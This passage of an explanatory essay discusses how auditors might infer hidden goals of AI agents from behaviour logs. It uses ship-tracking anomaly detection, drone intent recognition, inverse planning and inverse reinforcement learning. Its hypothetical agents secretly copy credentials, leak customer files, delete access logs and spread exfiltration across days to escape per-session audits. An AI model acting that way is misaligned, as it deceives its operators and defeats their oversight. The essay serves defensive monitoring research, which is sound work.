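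Authorities confirmed pollution in 7 per cent of cases. Lloyd's List does not make clear whether that is a share of all alerts (roughly 540 confirmed spills) or only of those checked (roughly 240). Either way, most alerts led to no confirmed pollution. Those alerts were not necessarily false, because oil can disperse before anyone arrives, so the chance of finding it depends on how quickly a country responds.

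EMSA's *CleanSeaNet* (2024) explains that a detection may turn out to be sewage or a natural feature such as an algal bloom, and that some discharges of oil are legal, so even a confirmed spill may not be an offence. An auditor of AI agents should likewise expect some alerts to be false and some confirmed events not to be violations. If reviewers check fewer than half of the alerts, the auditor will not know how often the detector is right.

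### Why unusual behaviour is weak evidence of intent

Each of EMSA's alert types has innocent explanations. A drifting ship may be under repair, and one waiting outside a port may have no berth. A sudden change of speed or heading may be a response to bad weather, and a missing position may result from poor reception. Mechanical trouble is common. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the main cause of failures in an analysis of ship accidents from 2014 to 2023.

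GeoTrackNet flagged fishing boats that were going fishing, because its training data contained too few similar trips. Global Fishing Watch, which monitors fishing from ship tracks, warns that its models can mistake a vessel that slows down and changes direction for one that is fishing. Its *Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing insights* describes behaviours such as long gaps in AIS as "signals of relative risk rather than proof of wrongdoing".

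A container ship carrying drugs on its usual route at its usual speed produces no anomaly. Lowering the anomaly threshold would not help to find it, because its track is as probable as those of the ships carrying legal cargo around it. How well unusual behaviour predicts wrongdoing therefore depends on whether the wrongdoing forces a ship to move differently. Transferring cargo at sea leaves a distinctive track because two ships have to meet, whereas hiding drugs in a container that was already due to sail leaves the ship's track unchanged.

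The same distinction applies to AI agents. An agent that secretly copies a database to an outside server has to make an unusual connection, but one that plants a weakness in session.py may not have to do anything unusual.

### What a baseline for agents would contain

A behavioural baseline for an agent would record how similar agents usually do similar work. For a bug-fixing agent, it could include which tools the agent calls and in what order, how many files it reads and changes, which outside addresses it contacts, how much data it sends, how much money it spends, and how long its messages are. The baseline would have to be specific to the type of task, much as GeoTrackNet compares ships only with others in the same part of the sea. Downloading thousands of records may be normal for an agent that prepares annual accounts but very strange for one that answers customers' questions.

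Suppose the company has logs from 1,000 earlier bug fixes, and the agent copied credentials.env to a temporary folder in 300 of them. The suspicious line in the login example would then look routine. If the agent had copied the file in only two, the auditor would have good reason to investigate, though the rarity alone would not explain why the agent did it.

Bollinger and colleagues give a similar example of how context changes the meaning of an action. They suggest that backing up data is normal in business hours, but that the same authorised action should raise an alert if it happens at 3 a.m. and sends the data to an external server. For an agent, the destination seems much more informative than the hour, since software can run overnight for ordinary reasons.

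The baseline also has to cover enough time. An agent could read a customer list on Monday, create a file-sharing account on Wednesday and upload a file on Friday, with each day's log looking normal. An auditor who examines one session at a time would miss the pattern, just as GeoTrackNet missed the cargo ship's return to port when it used eight-hour tracks.

The result also depends on whose behaviour counts as normal. If a company runs 500 purchasing agents on the same language model, and the model has a hidden preference for one supplier, all 500 may favour that supplier. Comparing the agents with each other would not reveal this preference, because it would be part of the baseline. The auditor would need a comparison from outside the group, such as purchases by human staff or by agents that use a different model.

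### Why the baseline keeps moving

Normal behaviour at sea changes with the seasons. Nguyen and colleagues measured this by training GeoTrackNet on data from January to March 2017 and testing it on later traffic. The average log likelihood, which measures how well the model predicted the tracks, barely changed for cargo ships and tankers, from −5.83 in March to −5.93 in September. For all vessels together, it fell from −6.53 to −7.43, largely because fishing boats behave very differently in summer. By March 2018 it had recovered to −6.76. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using separate models for different seasons or adding the season to the model.

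An AI agent's normal behaviour can change much more abruptly than a ship's. When a supplier replaces the language model, every agent that uses it may start to plan differently, write longer messages or choose other tools on the same day. New instructions, tools and tasks can have the same effect. The old pattern may never return the way summer fishing does, so an auditor cannot rely on waiting for another year of data.

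An auditor who keeps the old baseline after an update may receive many alerts about harmless changes. Learning a new baseline immediately stops these alerts but risks treating a harmful change as normal, because any hidden goal that arrived with the update would already be affecting the new data. The auditor at least needs to know when updates happen, and operators do not always control the timing. New types of task are also difficult to assess because there are no earlier examples to compare them with.

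### Which signals practitioners trust

The three specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about behavioural signs also considered which signals could distinguish an AI acting on its own from a person using AI for an attack. All three placed the most trust in the system's output. One sign they looked for was far more work than the task needs. For example, a human attacker with limited time might disguise one function in a program and rename a few variables, whereas an autonomous AI might disguise the entire codebase.

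Two of the specialists also pointed to effort out of proportion to the aim, such as an attack of the quality expected from a state intelligence service on a trivial, poorly defended target. Another possible sign was the lack of any trace that the attacker had bought stolen passwords or tools from others, as human attackers often do. An AI that carried out the whole attack itself would make no such purchases.

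They were less confident about individual decisions. In a single step, such as responding to a blocked connection, an autonomous AI may look just like one under human direction, but stranger choices might emerge over a whole operation. One specialist described an AI that had tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source code repository, which made little sense as a human attack.

All three distrusted timing as evidence. Constant activity and very fast actions can expose a crude system, but attackers have long added random delays, and an AI could act only during working hours. It might not need to disguise its timing, because a large task divided into ordinary steps can have ordinary timing.

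This ranking is of limited use for auditing hidden goals. It rests on three opinions and, more importantly, it concerns how autonomous AI differs from human attackers. An auditor usually knows that the subject is an AI agent and wants to know whether its purpose is legitimate. Innocent agents may also be excessively thorough, for example by rewriting a whole file to fix one line, and companies routinely use very capable models for trivial jobs. Signs that separate AI from people may therefore be much less useful for separating a well-behaved agent from one with a hidden goal.

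The specialists nevertheless favoured anomaly detection as the most practical method overall, and one considered it the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before. Bollinger and colleagues also heard the view that, in cybersecurity, human-written signatures of known threats have historically worked better than automatic anomaly alerts. Security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, so there is little evidence on which approach would work better for agents.

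An auditor could combine anomaly detection with rules like those behind EMSA's alerts. The rules would flag events that matter whether or not they are unusual, such as a password file leaving the company's network, and anomaly detection would look for problems the rules do not cover. The rules would keep working after a model update, but they would catch only the kinds of misconduct that someone had thought to describe.

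## Working back from actions to the goal that explains them

A broken rule or an anomaly alert can show an auditor that a log deserves a closer look, but not what goal the agent was pursuing. Goal recognition is a way to infer that goal by comparing the log with how an agent would sensibly behave if it had each candidate goal. Researchers also call it inverse planning, because planning software does the reverse, starting from a goal and searching for actions that achieve it.

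People routinely infer each other's goals from their actions. If a woman walks past two cafés and turns into a street with a third, she probably wasn't heading for either of the first two, because she could have reached them with less walking.

Two papers gave the method its modern form. The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people infer each other's goals, and compared its predictions with the judgements of people who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. Ramírez and Geffner (2010) showed how to do the calculation with ordinary planning software.

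### The calculation

In its simplest form, goal recognition takes five steps.

1. List the candidate goals.
2. Give each one a prior probability, meaning how likely it seemed before anyone looked at the log.
3. Find the cheapest plan that achieves each goal. The cost can be a number of steps, an amount of time or a sum of money.
4. Find the cheapest plan that achieves the goal and also includes the observed actions. The difference between the two costs is the extra cost of those actions for that goal.
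5. Turn the extra cost into a likelihood and combine it with the prior by Bayes' rule.

```
P(actions | G)  ∝  exp(−β × extra cost for G)

P(G | actions)  =  P(actions | G) × P(G) / total of P(actions | G) × P(G) over all listed goals
```

β is the degree of rationality that the auditor assumes. If β is zero, the agent acts at random and its actions reveal nothing about its goal. If β is very large, the agent never wastes a step, so a single detour rules a goal out. The exponential form is a Boltzmann distribution, which *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also uses to model what an observer would conclude from a plan.

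### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has seen only the first three lines of the login log. The agent has read the bug report, read login.py and session.py, and run the tests. The auditor considers goal A, to fix the login bug, and goal B, to write a user guide to the login page.

All of these actions are sensible steps towards fixing the bug, so the extra cost for A is 0. Someone writing a guide might read the code but wouldn't need the bug report or the test run, so the extra cost for B is 2. With β = 1, the likelihoods are in the ratio exp(0) to exp(−2), or 1 to 0.135. If the priors are equal, A has a probability of 1 ÷ 1.135 = 0.88, and B has 0.12. These probabilities depend on β, which reflects how rational the auditor assumes the agent is. A's probability would be 0.73 with β = 0.5 and 0.98 with β = 2.

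Now the auditor adds a third candidate, "A, then secretly C", where C is sending the database password to an outside server. An agent with this goal would also fix the bug, because that is its assignment and finishing it avoids attention. Its first three actions would be the same as under A, so this goal gets the same weight as A, which is 1. The probability of A falls to 1 ÷ 2.135 = 0.47, the secret goal also gets 0.47, and B gets 0.06.

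The log is the same, and only the list of goals has changed. Without the third candidate, the auditor would have been 88 per cent confident in A and would not have considered the theft. More evidence against B would have raised that confidence further, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list.

The fourth line of the log, where the agent copies credentials.env, may make one goal a better explanation than the other. If the tests run without the password, copying the file helps with the theft but is unnecessary for an honest repair. If the tests need the password, copying it is useful for both.

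| Candidate goal | After three actions | After the copy, if the tests don't need the password | After the copy, if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix the bug | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| B: write a guide | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| A, then secretly C | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

So the verdict depends on a fact about the test suite that the log doesn't contain, and on the auditor's priors. Equal priors make theft as likely as honest work, which is far too suspicious. If the auditor starts by assuming theft is 1,000 times less likely than an honest repair, then even after a copy that the tests didn't need, theft is still about 370 times less likely. Formal proofs have also shown that some goals explain the behaviour equally well, however much of it an observer records.

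### From planning software to language models

To use a planner, somebody has to describe the agent's world formally, usually by listing every available action, the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. In Ramírez and Geffner's method, the planner then solves two problems for every candidate goal, which can be very slow when plans are long.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method based on landmarks, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. The software works out each goal's landmarks once, then scores the goal by the share of them that the agent has already performed. In the login example, changing the faulty code would be a landmark of the repair. The landmark that distinguishes the theft is sending the password out, which happens last, so an auditor counting landmarks would tend to recognise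 the theft only after the password had been sent.

Nobody has written a formal description of everything a software agent can do, so an auditor would probably ask a language model to rank the possible goals. Gusmão and colleagues tested how well models do this in four standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. They gave each model the rules of the domain, a list of candidate goals (about 14 on average) and between 10 and 100 per cent of the agent's actions. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the true goal first or joint first.

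| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | With 50% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead is less impressive because, with a tenth of the actions, it tied nearly five goals for first place on average, compared with 1.3 for landmark counting. GPT-4o did almost no better with ten times as much evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it was relying on general knowledge of which goals are likely and not updating on what the agent did. Its written explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour whichever goal was listed first.

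All of these models are older than the best ones now available, and the instructions required them to give scores before any reasoning, which may have hurt their performance. Newer models might do much better. But the test was also easier than an audit, because the true goal was always on the list, every recorded action was accurate, and no agent was trying to hide anything.

### What a drone is trying to do

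Counter-drone teams may have only seconds to decide whether an approaching drone is dangerous, so they need to recognise its goal quickly. *An Intent Modeling and Inference Framework for Autonomous and Remotely Piloted Aerial Systems* (Kaza, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines a drone's intent by its critical waypoints, which are the places it must pass through to carry out its mission, and by how it flies between them.

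Their example library covers four intents a drone might have near a protected site. A drone making a direct attack flies into the site or drops something on it. A surveillance drone passes several regions along the boundary to film from different angles. A criminal drone approaches the edge to drop off or pick up a package, then escapes. A harmless drone has no mission involving the site.

This library poses the same difficulty as the secret goal in the login example. One attack pattern passes through three regions in the same order as a surveillance flight before turning toward the site. Until that turn, the waypoints fit both intents equally well, and only the style of flying could distinguish them.

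Kaza and colleagues tested the approach on simulated radar tracks of attack, surveillance and harmless flights, 480 in two dimensions and 1,712 in three. A neural network classified each flight from its velocity, acceleration and rate of turn. After about 5 seconds of tracking, it was right 83 per cent of the time in two dimensions and 78 per cent in three. After 15 seconds, its accuracy rose to 94 and 91 per cent. The attacking drones flew at 15 to 25 metres a second, so they would get 225 to 375 metres closer in those 15 seconds.

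The shorter observation time could also mislead. In one attack, the 5-second classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, surveillance, rose steadily, while the 15-second version settled on the right one. The rising confidence did not indicate accuracy, because the classifier kept receiving the same misleading features.

The simulation probably made the task too easy. Harmless drones flew at 5 to 12 metres a second and surveillance drones at 5 to 15, so speed alone nearly separated the attacks from everything else, whereas a real attacker could fly more slowly.

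Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *AeroIntent*, set a harder test. They simulated 990 flights using 22 flight programs, each with its own way of carrying out one of five intents: crossing the area, reconnaissance, probing the defences without attacking, striking a target, and escaping. They tested the system on flights from programs it had never seen, much as a real attacker might use an unfamiliar route.

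One system inferred a drone's intent by giving a small language model the drone's radar track, measurements calculated from the track (such as how directly the drone was flying), one camera image and a definition of each of five possible intents. It identified the intent correctly in 71.6 per cent of flights, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its average F1 score across the five intents improved as the flight went on.

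| Share of the radar track seen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 100% | 70% |

The averages combine very different results. The system recognised 94 per cent of strikes but only 24 per cent of probes. One reason may be that its training data included only one probing program. Another may be that a probe looks like the start of a strike until the drone turns back. For an auditor, the equivalent of a probe would be an agent that tests whether it can reach a forbidden database and then withdraws. These results suggest that a classifier would be most likely to misidentify this sort of goal.

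In *Uncovering drone intentions using control physics informed machine learning*, Perrusquía, Guo and colleagues (2024) call inferring a drone's intention from observations alone "inherently unreliable". They build the physics of flight into their model so that it has less to learn from examples. Software agents obey no such physics, but they have characteristic ways of planning that may also be worth modelling.

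Bookman, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous system identification and exploitation through observation of behavior*, tried to use the tracks of aircraft that plan their own routes to predict their targets. The aircraft flew in a region with several valuable targets behind known defences. A network trained to predict targets directly from tracks would need a lot of data, and retraining whenever the targets moved. So they first identified the path-planning algorithm from the aircraft's track, then used that knowledge to predict the aircraft's likely targets. They could distinguish classes of algorithm with high accuracy from the track alone.

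An auditor who knows which language model drives an agent could give the same model each candidate goal in turn, record what it does, and see which record most resembles the log. This would replace the guess about β with the model's actual behaviour. The method would work less well if the operator had retrained the model, since a hidden goal might have come from the retraining.

### Agents with habits

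The basic formula treats any departure from the optimal plan as a random slip. It also ignores how many equally good plans the agent had to choose from, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the purchasing agent can buy from five approved suppliers at the same price and chooses Supplier X ten times in a row. Choosing Supplier X costs nothing extra whether the agent wants only to buy supplies or also wants to enrich Supplier X, so the two goals appear equally well supported.

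A fuller version of the calculation divides the weight of each plan by the total weight of all the plans for that goal. An honest agent that picks among the five at random would choose Supplier X ten times in a row about once in 9.8 million attempts, while an agent that favours Supplier X would do so nearly every time. The record is therefore very strong evidence for the secret goal if an honest agent would pick at random. However, an honest agent that always takes the first name on the list would leave the same record, so the auditor has to know something about the agent's habits before drawing any conclusion.

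*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) presents a method that learns such habits from examples. For each candidate goal, the method trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, to imitate agents known to have that goal. When a new record arrives, it compares the observed actions with those each policy would have chosen and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference.

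The GRAIL paper gives the example of someone who can walk to the grocery by two equally quick routes and always takes the one that goes north through a park. One morning this person sets off east. A method that considers only efficiency cannot distinguish a trip to the grocery from a trip to the office, because walking east is an efficient way to reach both. GRAIL would infer that the person is going to the office, because their habit is to walk north to the grocery.

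Elhadad and colleagues tested a version of this on a grid nine squares wide, with two possible goals and an agent that always took its preferred route. Given 20 to 40 per cent of the path, an existing method based on reinforcement learning had an F1 score of only 0.3 to 0.5, while all three versions of GRAIL scored a perfect 1.0. Much of this gain comes from the set-up, because an observer who knew the agent's habits could tell the goal from its first move.

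GRAIL's advantage was smaller or absent in other tests. When the agent made pointless turns on the way to one of six goals and the observer saw a tenth of its path, GRAIL raised F1 from 0.31 to between 0.42 and 0.47. When the agent took the shortest route to one of two goals, again with a tenth of the path visible, the older method scored 0.80, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for GRAIL.

GRAIL needs examples of every goal, though only a few of each (seven were enough on the grid). A company may have thousands of logs from agents fixing bugs and none from agents fixing bugs while secretly stealing passwords. Elhadad and colleagues also state that their method assumes a known and complete list of goals.

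### Agents with mistaken beliefs

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goals. Someone who walks past the nearest café may prefer the next one, or may think the nearest is closed. Similarly, a coding agent may copy a password file because it wrongly believes the tests need it. The auditor would see an unnecessary step and mistake it for evidence of theft.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates beliefs and preferences separately, then uses both to predict where someone is going. They trained it on simulated pedestrians who chose among 24 destinations and wrongly believed some of them were closed. The system's input was ten earlier walks by the same pedestrian, five recent ones, and part of the current one. A pedestrian who had stopped visiting a favourite place might now think it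 was closed.

With half of the current walk visible, the system identified the right destination 36 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for an inverse planner built on the formula above and 4 per cent for random guessing. With the whole walk visible, the inverse planner reached 93 per cent and the new system only 56 per cent. The planner did better partly because it had the right model of how the pedestrians moved, and the researchers had tuned its β on walks whose destinations they knew.

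Pedestrians' beliefs were harder to infer than their destinations. The system's F1 score for identifying which places a pedestrian wrongly believed were closed was only 33 per cent, even though it had trained on records of simulated pedestrians' beliefs, a kind of record that auditors would not have.

Doering and colleagues also explicitly assume that the possible goals are fixed and known in advance, and that pedestrians take something close to the shortest path. They write that adversarial routing would "sever the link between intention and behavior". The method is therefore a poor fit for covert goal pursuit, because an agent that plans its actions to mislead an observer breaks the assumption the inference depends on.

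Language-model agents also make mistakes that look like the pursuit of a different goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on grids of various sizes, choosing one move at a time with the whole grid visible. The model chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, 79 per cent on the largest and 67 per cent on the most maze-like.

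Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct, from the model's activations, where the model represented itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this reconstructed one, which suggests that the agent was often moving sensibly towards a goal whose location it had wrong. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude instead that the agent cared less about the goal in difficult grids.

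That figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, some of the matches would occur by chance. The reconstructed maps were blurry, and overall the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers also had little success changing the agent's moves by altering its activations, so they have not shown that these internal maps drive its behaviour. Still, an outside auditor could not make this comparison without access to the agent's internals.

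Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to establish what an agent is pursuing. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability to reach its goal, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well for now because it finds that useful.

They also found a case where the agent's behaviour suggested a goal that nobody had set. In some grids the agent needed a key to open a door, and it collected the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

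An inverse planner whose candidate goals included "collect the key, then reach the goal" would give that candidate substantial weight. This would be correct in a limited sense, because assuming the agent is drawn to keys does help predict its actions. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An auditor who found similar detours in a company's logs could easily mistake an association left over from training for a hidden plan.

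## Why the same actions fit more than one goal

Even a complete log of an honest agent would often not reveal its goal, because several goals can fit the same behaviour perfectly. Researchers have proved that this can happen even when the observer knows what the agent does in every situation it meets. Short records, incomplete lists of goals and agents with odd habits may therefore not explain all the errors in these tests.

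Most of these results come from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each step an agent might take, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's policy and tries to recover the reward function, which stands for the agent's goal.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

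Researchers have known about this problem from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found a large set of them. The extreme case is a constant reward, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) describe as the usual example in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every step earns the same reward, all choices are equally good, so anything the agent does is optimal. The login log is therefore fully consistent with an agent that has no preferences at all.

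Ng and Russell suggested preferring reward functions that make the observed policy look much better than its alternatives. This rule of thumb excludes the constant reward, but it is the analyst's assumption, and an agent with a strong hidden goal might satisfy it too.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which differences between reward functions stay hidden, even with unlimited data. Some of these differences are harmless. An analyst can attach a credit to each situation, pay it when the agent arrives and take it back when the agent leaves:

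```
new reward = old reward + γ × credit(next situation) − credit(current situation)
```

γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is close to 1 and an agent earns 10 points for finishing a repair and nothing before that. With suitable credits, it would instead earn 4 points for reading the bug report, 3 for editing the code and 3 for finishing. This looks like an agent that enjoys reading bug reports. But it would lose the 4 points again if it went back to the start, so it has no reason to read reports for their own sake. The two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every environment, and an auditor loses nothing by confusing them.

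Other differences matter a great deal once circumstances change. Suppose two agents post updates to a shared inbox, where a manager opens half of each agent's updates and a supplier opens the other half. The first agent values an update at 10 points if the manager opens it and 0 if the supplier does. The second agent has the opposite preference. Posting is worth 5 points on average to both agents, so they post equally often. If the manager leaves and only the supplier reads the inbox, posting becomes worth nothing to the first agent and 10 points to the second.

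Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the old record perfectly and still assign any value at all to every action whose consequences have changed. They let the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself, which seems right for an audit, since a goal is an outcome.

An agent's record also gives an auditor little evidence of how it would act in situations it has never been in. If a competent bug-fixing agent has never opened the payroll database, an auditor can infer that opening it was not worth more to the agent than its ordinary work, but the agent might do almost anything once inside.

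Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, call the reward functions that fit the same behaviour the "feasible set". These reward functions can imply different actions in a new setting, so the paper argues that an analyst needs another criterion for choosing among them. Observing the agent in sufficiently different environments can also narrow the set. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for one class of partly random agents, such observations can identify the reward up to a constant.

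### A capable thief or a clumsy helper

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward function into actions, including any mistakes and biases. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. They were writing about human preferences, but the proof applies to any agent.

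Suppose that a company asks an agent to repair the button that exports customer records, and the agent leaves this log:

```
14:10:07  read     bug-report-502.txt
14:11:30  copy     customers.csv  ->  /shared/public/
14:12:02  run      export test (passes)
14:12:40  delete   access.log
14:13:05  message  "Fixed the export button and tidied up."
```

| Log entry | A competent agent that wants to leak the records | A clumsy agent that wants to fix the button |
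|---|---|---|
| Copies the customer file to a public folder | Puts it where an accomplice can collect it | Needs data for the test and doesn't check who can read the folder |
| Deletes the access log | Destroys the evidence | Mistakes it for a leftover from its own test |
| Reports that it "tidied up" | Gives an innocent account of the deletion | Describes what it thinks it did |

Both explanations account for every line of the log. A longer log might make one seem more natural, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that no amount of observation can decide between them without some assumption about the planner. This remains true even when auditors watch the agent in many environments, which can remove other kinds of ambiguity.

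Perhaps the auditor should simply prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any planner p and reward function R, they define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward function as the original planner would treat its negative. The opposite planner with the opposite reward then produces exactly the same behaviour:

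```
(−p)(−R) = p(R)
```

In the example, this gives an agent that wants to keep the customer records private but reliably does what is worst for that aim. Its description is only two minus signs longer than the competent thief's, so simplicity gives the auditor very little reason to choose between an agent that wants to leak the records and one that wants to protect them.

Other strange explanations are also short. The agent might want nothing and act from habit, or its only wish might be to do exactly what it does at each moment. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, such explanations are about as simple as any that fit the agent's actions. They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated, because it has to specify exactly which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

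They offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. If an agent does contain something like a goal and a planner, the shortest description of its behaviour might have to include them, even if that makes the description complicated. But this objection does not affect the argument about opposite planners, which holds however simple the sensible explanation is.

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions lead people to reject the possibility that an agent is perfectly sabotaging its own wishes, even though the log contains no evidence against it.

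### How much an assumption about competence restores

The usual reply is that an auditor can make these assumptions too, and that modest ones are enough. One is the Boltzmann assumption behind the goal-recognition formula: the agent makes mistakes, but makes them less often the worse they are for its goal. Skalse and colleagues show that, if this is true and the auditor knows β, the agent's policy determines its goal except for the shifting credits and the trade-offs between possible outcomes of the same action. Such an agent reveals more about its goal than a perfect one, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad that mistake is for the goal.

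Assuming that an agent's mistakes are random would help with the export log, because an agent that chose folders at random would seldom leak to the same one repeatedly. But a habit can look like a goal, as with the purchasing agent that always takes the first supplier on its list. If the exporting agent always uses the public folder because the examples it learned from did so, an auditor who assumes its mistakes are random will mistake this habit for a goal.

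So the reply depends on how wrong the assumed model of behaviour can be before the inferred goal is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this question and points out that the standard models of behaviour are known to be wrong in most applications. It cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which an inaccurate model led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved.

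Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied observers who are wrong about which options an agent had, a mistake that can be catastrophic in some cases. An auditor could easily make this mistake with the export log. If the agent had permission to write only to the public folder, its choice of folder is no evidence of what it wanted, but an auditor who doesn't know about the permissions could mistake the export for theft.

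In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann assumption to GPT-OSS-20B, which had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. From the model's moves, they inferred how much it valued each square, then predicted moves they had held back. Their predictions were right 29.2 per cent of the time for moves the model made before reasoning and 45.2 per cent for moves it made afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four possible moves.

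Okcu and colleagues described each square using the model's activations, so an outside auditor would probably do worse. The low scores do not rule out a stable goal, since the researchers compared moves only by the square each one led to. The same method recovered the task's structure much better when they trained it on a perfect planner's moves. This suggests that the way the agent chose its moves made its values hard to recover, at least as much as the method did.

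An agent may make a bad move because it is wrong about where it is, because it prefers a bad outcome, or because it fails to act on what it believes and wants. All three can produce similar behaviour. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. An auditor who had only the log could easily assume that the model had not known about the wall.

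An agent's accuracy may also vary within a single log. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent's moves were less accurate when the goal was further away, so no single value of β would fit a whole journey. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. Errors increased with the difficulty of the task, which an auditor could measure and allow for.

The best agents of 2026 are much more competent than GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, so their serious errors on easy tasks are harder to explain as clumsiness. The auditor still needs test results or earlier logs, because the suspicious log doesn't show how well the particular agent usually performs on that kind of task.

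### Predicting an agent in a new situation

A regulator may care less about an agent's exact goal than about what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked which actions an observer can rule out in a situation where nobody has yet seen the agent. They assumed that the agent always picks the action it expects to work best, and that the observer knows how to measure success and has data on the results of every available action. An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has much less information.

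The agent predicts the results of its actions using a world model, an internal representation of what causes what. Bellot and colleagues call an agent grounded if this model gives the correct probabilities for the results of each action in the setting where the observer watched the agent. This is plausible for an agent that trained extensively in that setting. The model may still be wrong about other settings, and the observer can't see the model.

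An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out an option only if one other option looks better to the agent under every world model that fits the record.

The observer calculates the preference gap, which is the agent's expected success from a first option minus its expected success from a second. Success runs from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from −1 to 1. If the smallest gap that fits the record is above zero, the agent will not choose the second option.

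Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for cases where somebody forces a feature of the world to take a particular value. When an action either succeeds or fails, the observer has no further information about the case, and the agent's choice does not affect the feature, the theorem reduces to this:

```
smallest possible gap = S1 − S2 − (1 − P)
```

P is the share of observed cases in which the feature already had that value. S1 is the share in which the feature had that value and option 1 succeeded, and S2 is the same for option 2. The last term, 1 − P, is the share in which the feature had some other value. Nobody knows what would happen in those cases if the feature changed. In the worst case for option 1, the agent believes option 2 would succeed in all of them and option 1 in none.

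Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which they number 0 and 1. Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of the observed patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the system prefers treatment 1. Then doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of the observed patients had. At that level, treatment 1 had succeeded in 40 per cent of all cases and treatment 0 in 20 per cent:

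```
treatment 1 over treatment 0:  0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4
treatment 0 over treatment 1:  0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8
```

Both results are below zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The record counts for something, because without it both bounds would be −1, and it leans towards treatment 1. But Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit every observation and lead to opposite choices:

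| Situation | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, under either model | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| Second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The system has the same goal in every row, which is to make patients better. Its choice is uncertain because the observer doesn't know what it believes about the 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change.

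Prediction fails for situations that are rare in the record. In the simplified formula, S1 cannot exceed P, so the gap can be positive only if the feature had the required value in more than half of the observed cases. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients already had that blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for 80 per cent of them and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. The smallest gap would be 0.72 − 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.26, so the observer could rule out treatment 0.

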